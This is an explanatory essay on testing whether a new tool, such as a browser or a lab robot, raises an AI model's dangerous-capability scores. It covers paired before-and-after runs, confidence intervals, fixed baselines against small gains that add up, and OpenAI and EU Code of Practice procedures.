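Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a smaller test can lead to a larger one. For each of its automated "scalable evaluations", OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a deployment may have reached the capability threshold. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the High capability threshold and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can recommend safeguards or ask for a deeper study, called a "deep dive".

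Suppose the indicative threshold on a set of biology questions is 60%, and a model goes from 50% to 65% when it gets a browser. The score doesn't show whether a novice could do more in a laboratory with the product's help. A deep dive could measure that directly through an uplift study with novices. The group could also save time by skipping the study and treating the product as High, but then nobody would learn how much the browser had helped.

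This arrangement works badly when the automated test can't measure what the tool adds. A model gets the same score on a written biology test with or without a laboratory robot, so adding the robot never triggers a closer look. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check its scalable evaluations. These are the right remedy if some of them examine products that passed, because studying only the products that failed wouldn't show how often the automated tests miss a dangerous capability.

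### A before-and-after test

A developer can measure what a tool adds by running the same model with and without it. Both versions should have the same weights, reasoning effort and low rate of refusals, and their instructions should differ only where they describe the tool. If the product also has a new scaffold, a third version with the new scaffold but without the new tool would separate the two effects.

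The next step is to choose the tasks before anyone sees a result. Tasks that the model narrowly fails are the most useful, because a tool can't raise the success rate on a task the model always solves and may not help enough on one that is far beyond it. If the tool is a browser, the developer also has to check that the solutions aren't online.

Both versions then get the same budget of tokens, time and attempts, which isolates the effect of the tool. If the product will allow longer runs, the developer should also test the new version under the product's real limits, which are closer to what customers will get.

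After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, because the browser crashed, or because it refused the task. The European Commission includes this kind of inspection in the engineering support that full evaluations need. New successes should be checked too, in case the model looked up the answer.

Developers also need to check that the test itself works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares a model with itself, which should show no difference, and then checks that the test detects changes known to have an effect. A developer could run the old version twice, then run it with a severely reduced token budget. The first check matters because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces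 software for comparing test results.

These smaller tests are not very expensive. AISI reported a cost of about $10 per run for long cyber tasks. At that rate, running two versions on 400 tasks would cost about $8,000, plus the time to read the transcripts.

Finally, the developer compares the new score with the old one and with the threshold. Both comparisons depend on how much of the result is due to chance.

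### When is a ten-point gain real?

Suppose the old version solves 30% of 100 tasks, and the new version solves 40% of a different 100 tasks drawn from the same pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for such comparisons. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is the square root of the two scores' variances added together:

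√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so it runs from about −3 to +23 points. The tool may have had no effect, or it may have added more than 20 points. The result is inconclusive, and reporting it as "no effect" would be a mistake. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks for each version, it falls to about 3.4 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 17, so the gain is probably real, though its size is still uncertain.

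Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the error with less testing. If each version gets a separate set, one may get easier tasks by luck. The developer can remove that source of error by comparing the two versions' results on each shared task. The table shows two ways the versions could score 30% and 40% on the same 100 tasks.

| | Both solve | Only the new version solves | Only the old version solves | Neither solves | Standard error |
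|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same tasks | 25 | 15 | 5 | 55 | 4.4 points |
| Mostly different tasks | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 7.0 points |

In the first case, the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, so 100 shared tasks can detect a difference that two separate sets of 100 couldn't. In the second, pairing gives a slightly larger error than the 6.7 points for separate sets, because the two versions tend to fail on different tasks. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, so the first case should be more common. A new tool can still produce the second if it changes how the model does the tasks.

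Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve it on one run and fail on the next. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this randomness usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a 13.2-point difference if each model answers every question once, and a 7.5-point difference if each answers every question ten times.

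But ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent tasks, and neither do ten tasks about the same server. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 400-task result above, its real error would be between 5.6 and 8.4 points, and the gain would be inconclusive again.

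Many sets of dangerous-capability tasks are much smaller than this. If both versions attempt the same 40 tasks once each and get different results on about a fifth of them, Miller's formula implies that the test can reliably detect only gains of nearly 20 percentage points or more.

Showing that a tool adds nothing important is harder still. A developer has to decide beforehand how small a gain it will ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below that figure. If the limit were 5 points and both versions scored 30% on separate sets of 400 tasks, the interval would still reach above 6 points, so the developer couldn't make the claim. The developer has to set the limit beforehand because a company keen to launch can always find the observed gain acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same argument for the Code's risk tiers,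 which developers define before they decide whether to deploy.

Comparing the new score with the threshold can be conclusive even when comparing it with the old score is not. A score of 40% on 100 tasks has a confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. If the indicative threshold is 60%, the product is below it whether the tool added 2 points or 15, though the developer still needs a safety margin for later improvements. If the threshold is 45%, the product may already have reached it, even if the gain over the old score isn't statistically significant.

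### Small gains that add up

A company can pass all of these tests and still end up with a much more dangerous product. Suppose it updates a product once a month, and each update adds 2 points to a dangerous-capability test score that started at 30%. The company compares each version with the previous one, using a separate set of 400 tasks for each. With sets of that size, it can only reliably distinguish a difference from chance if the difference is at least about 6.5 points, so it will usually find nothing. After ten months the score is 50%. Each decision to skip a full assessment was defensible on the evidence the company had, but the last product it fully assessed scored 20 points lower.

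Testing against a fixed baseline largely solves this problem. The company compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the measured gap includes all the gains since then. After three changes, the gap is 6 points, which the test could still miss by chance. By the fifth change, the gap is 10 points and the test has about an 85% chance of detecting it. If the company also compares each score with the threshold, it may have reason to act sooner.

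The Code's rules on reference models have a similar effect. A reference model must normally have completed the full process, so a developer can't easily approve one version because it resembles the last and then use that version as the reference for the next. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the European Commission gives the developer six months to find another or complete the missing assessments.

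Websites and software change, so to maintain a fixed baseline the company has to keep the old version working and rerun it alongside the new one. Tasks also become less useful as models solve most of them or are trained on the solutions. Eventually the company needs new tasks, a full assessment and a new baseline, which is a good reason to keep some periodic testing. The threshold should stay the same when the baseline changes, because otherwise gains made since the old baseline would no longer be counted.

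Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests of changes with no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if evaluators respond to an alarm by repeating the test with more tasks before starting an in-depth investigation.

Adding up the gains measured separately for each tool can also give the wrong total, because tools can work together. With a browser and a terminal, a model can find a published attack and run it, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. A company that tested each tool with the other switched off would miss this. Each new tool therefore needs testing with all the product's other tools connected.
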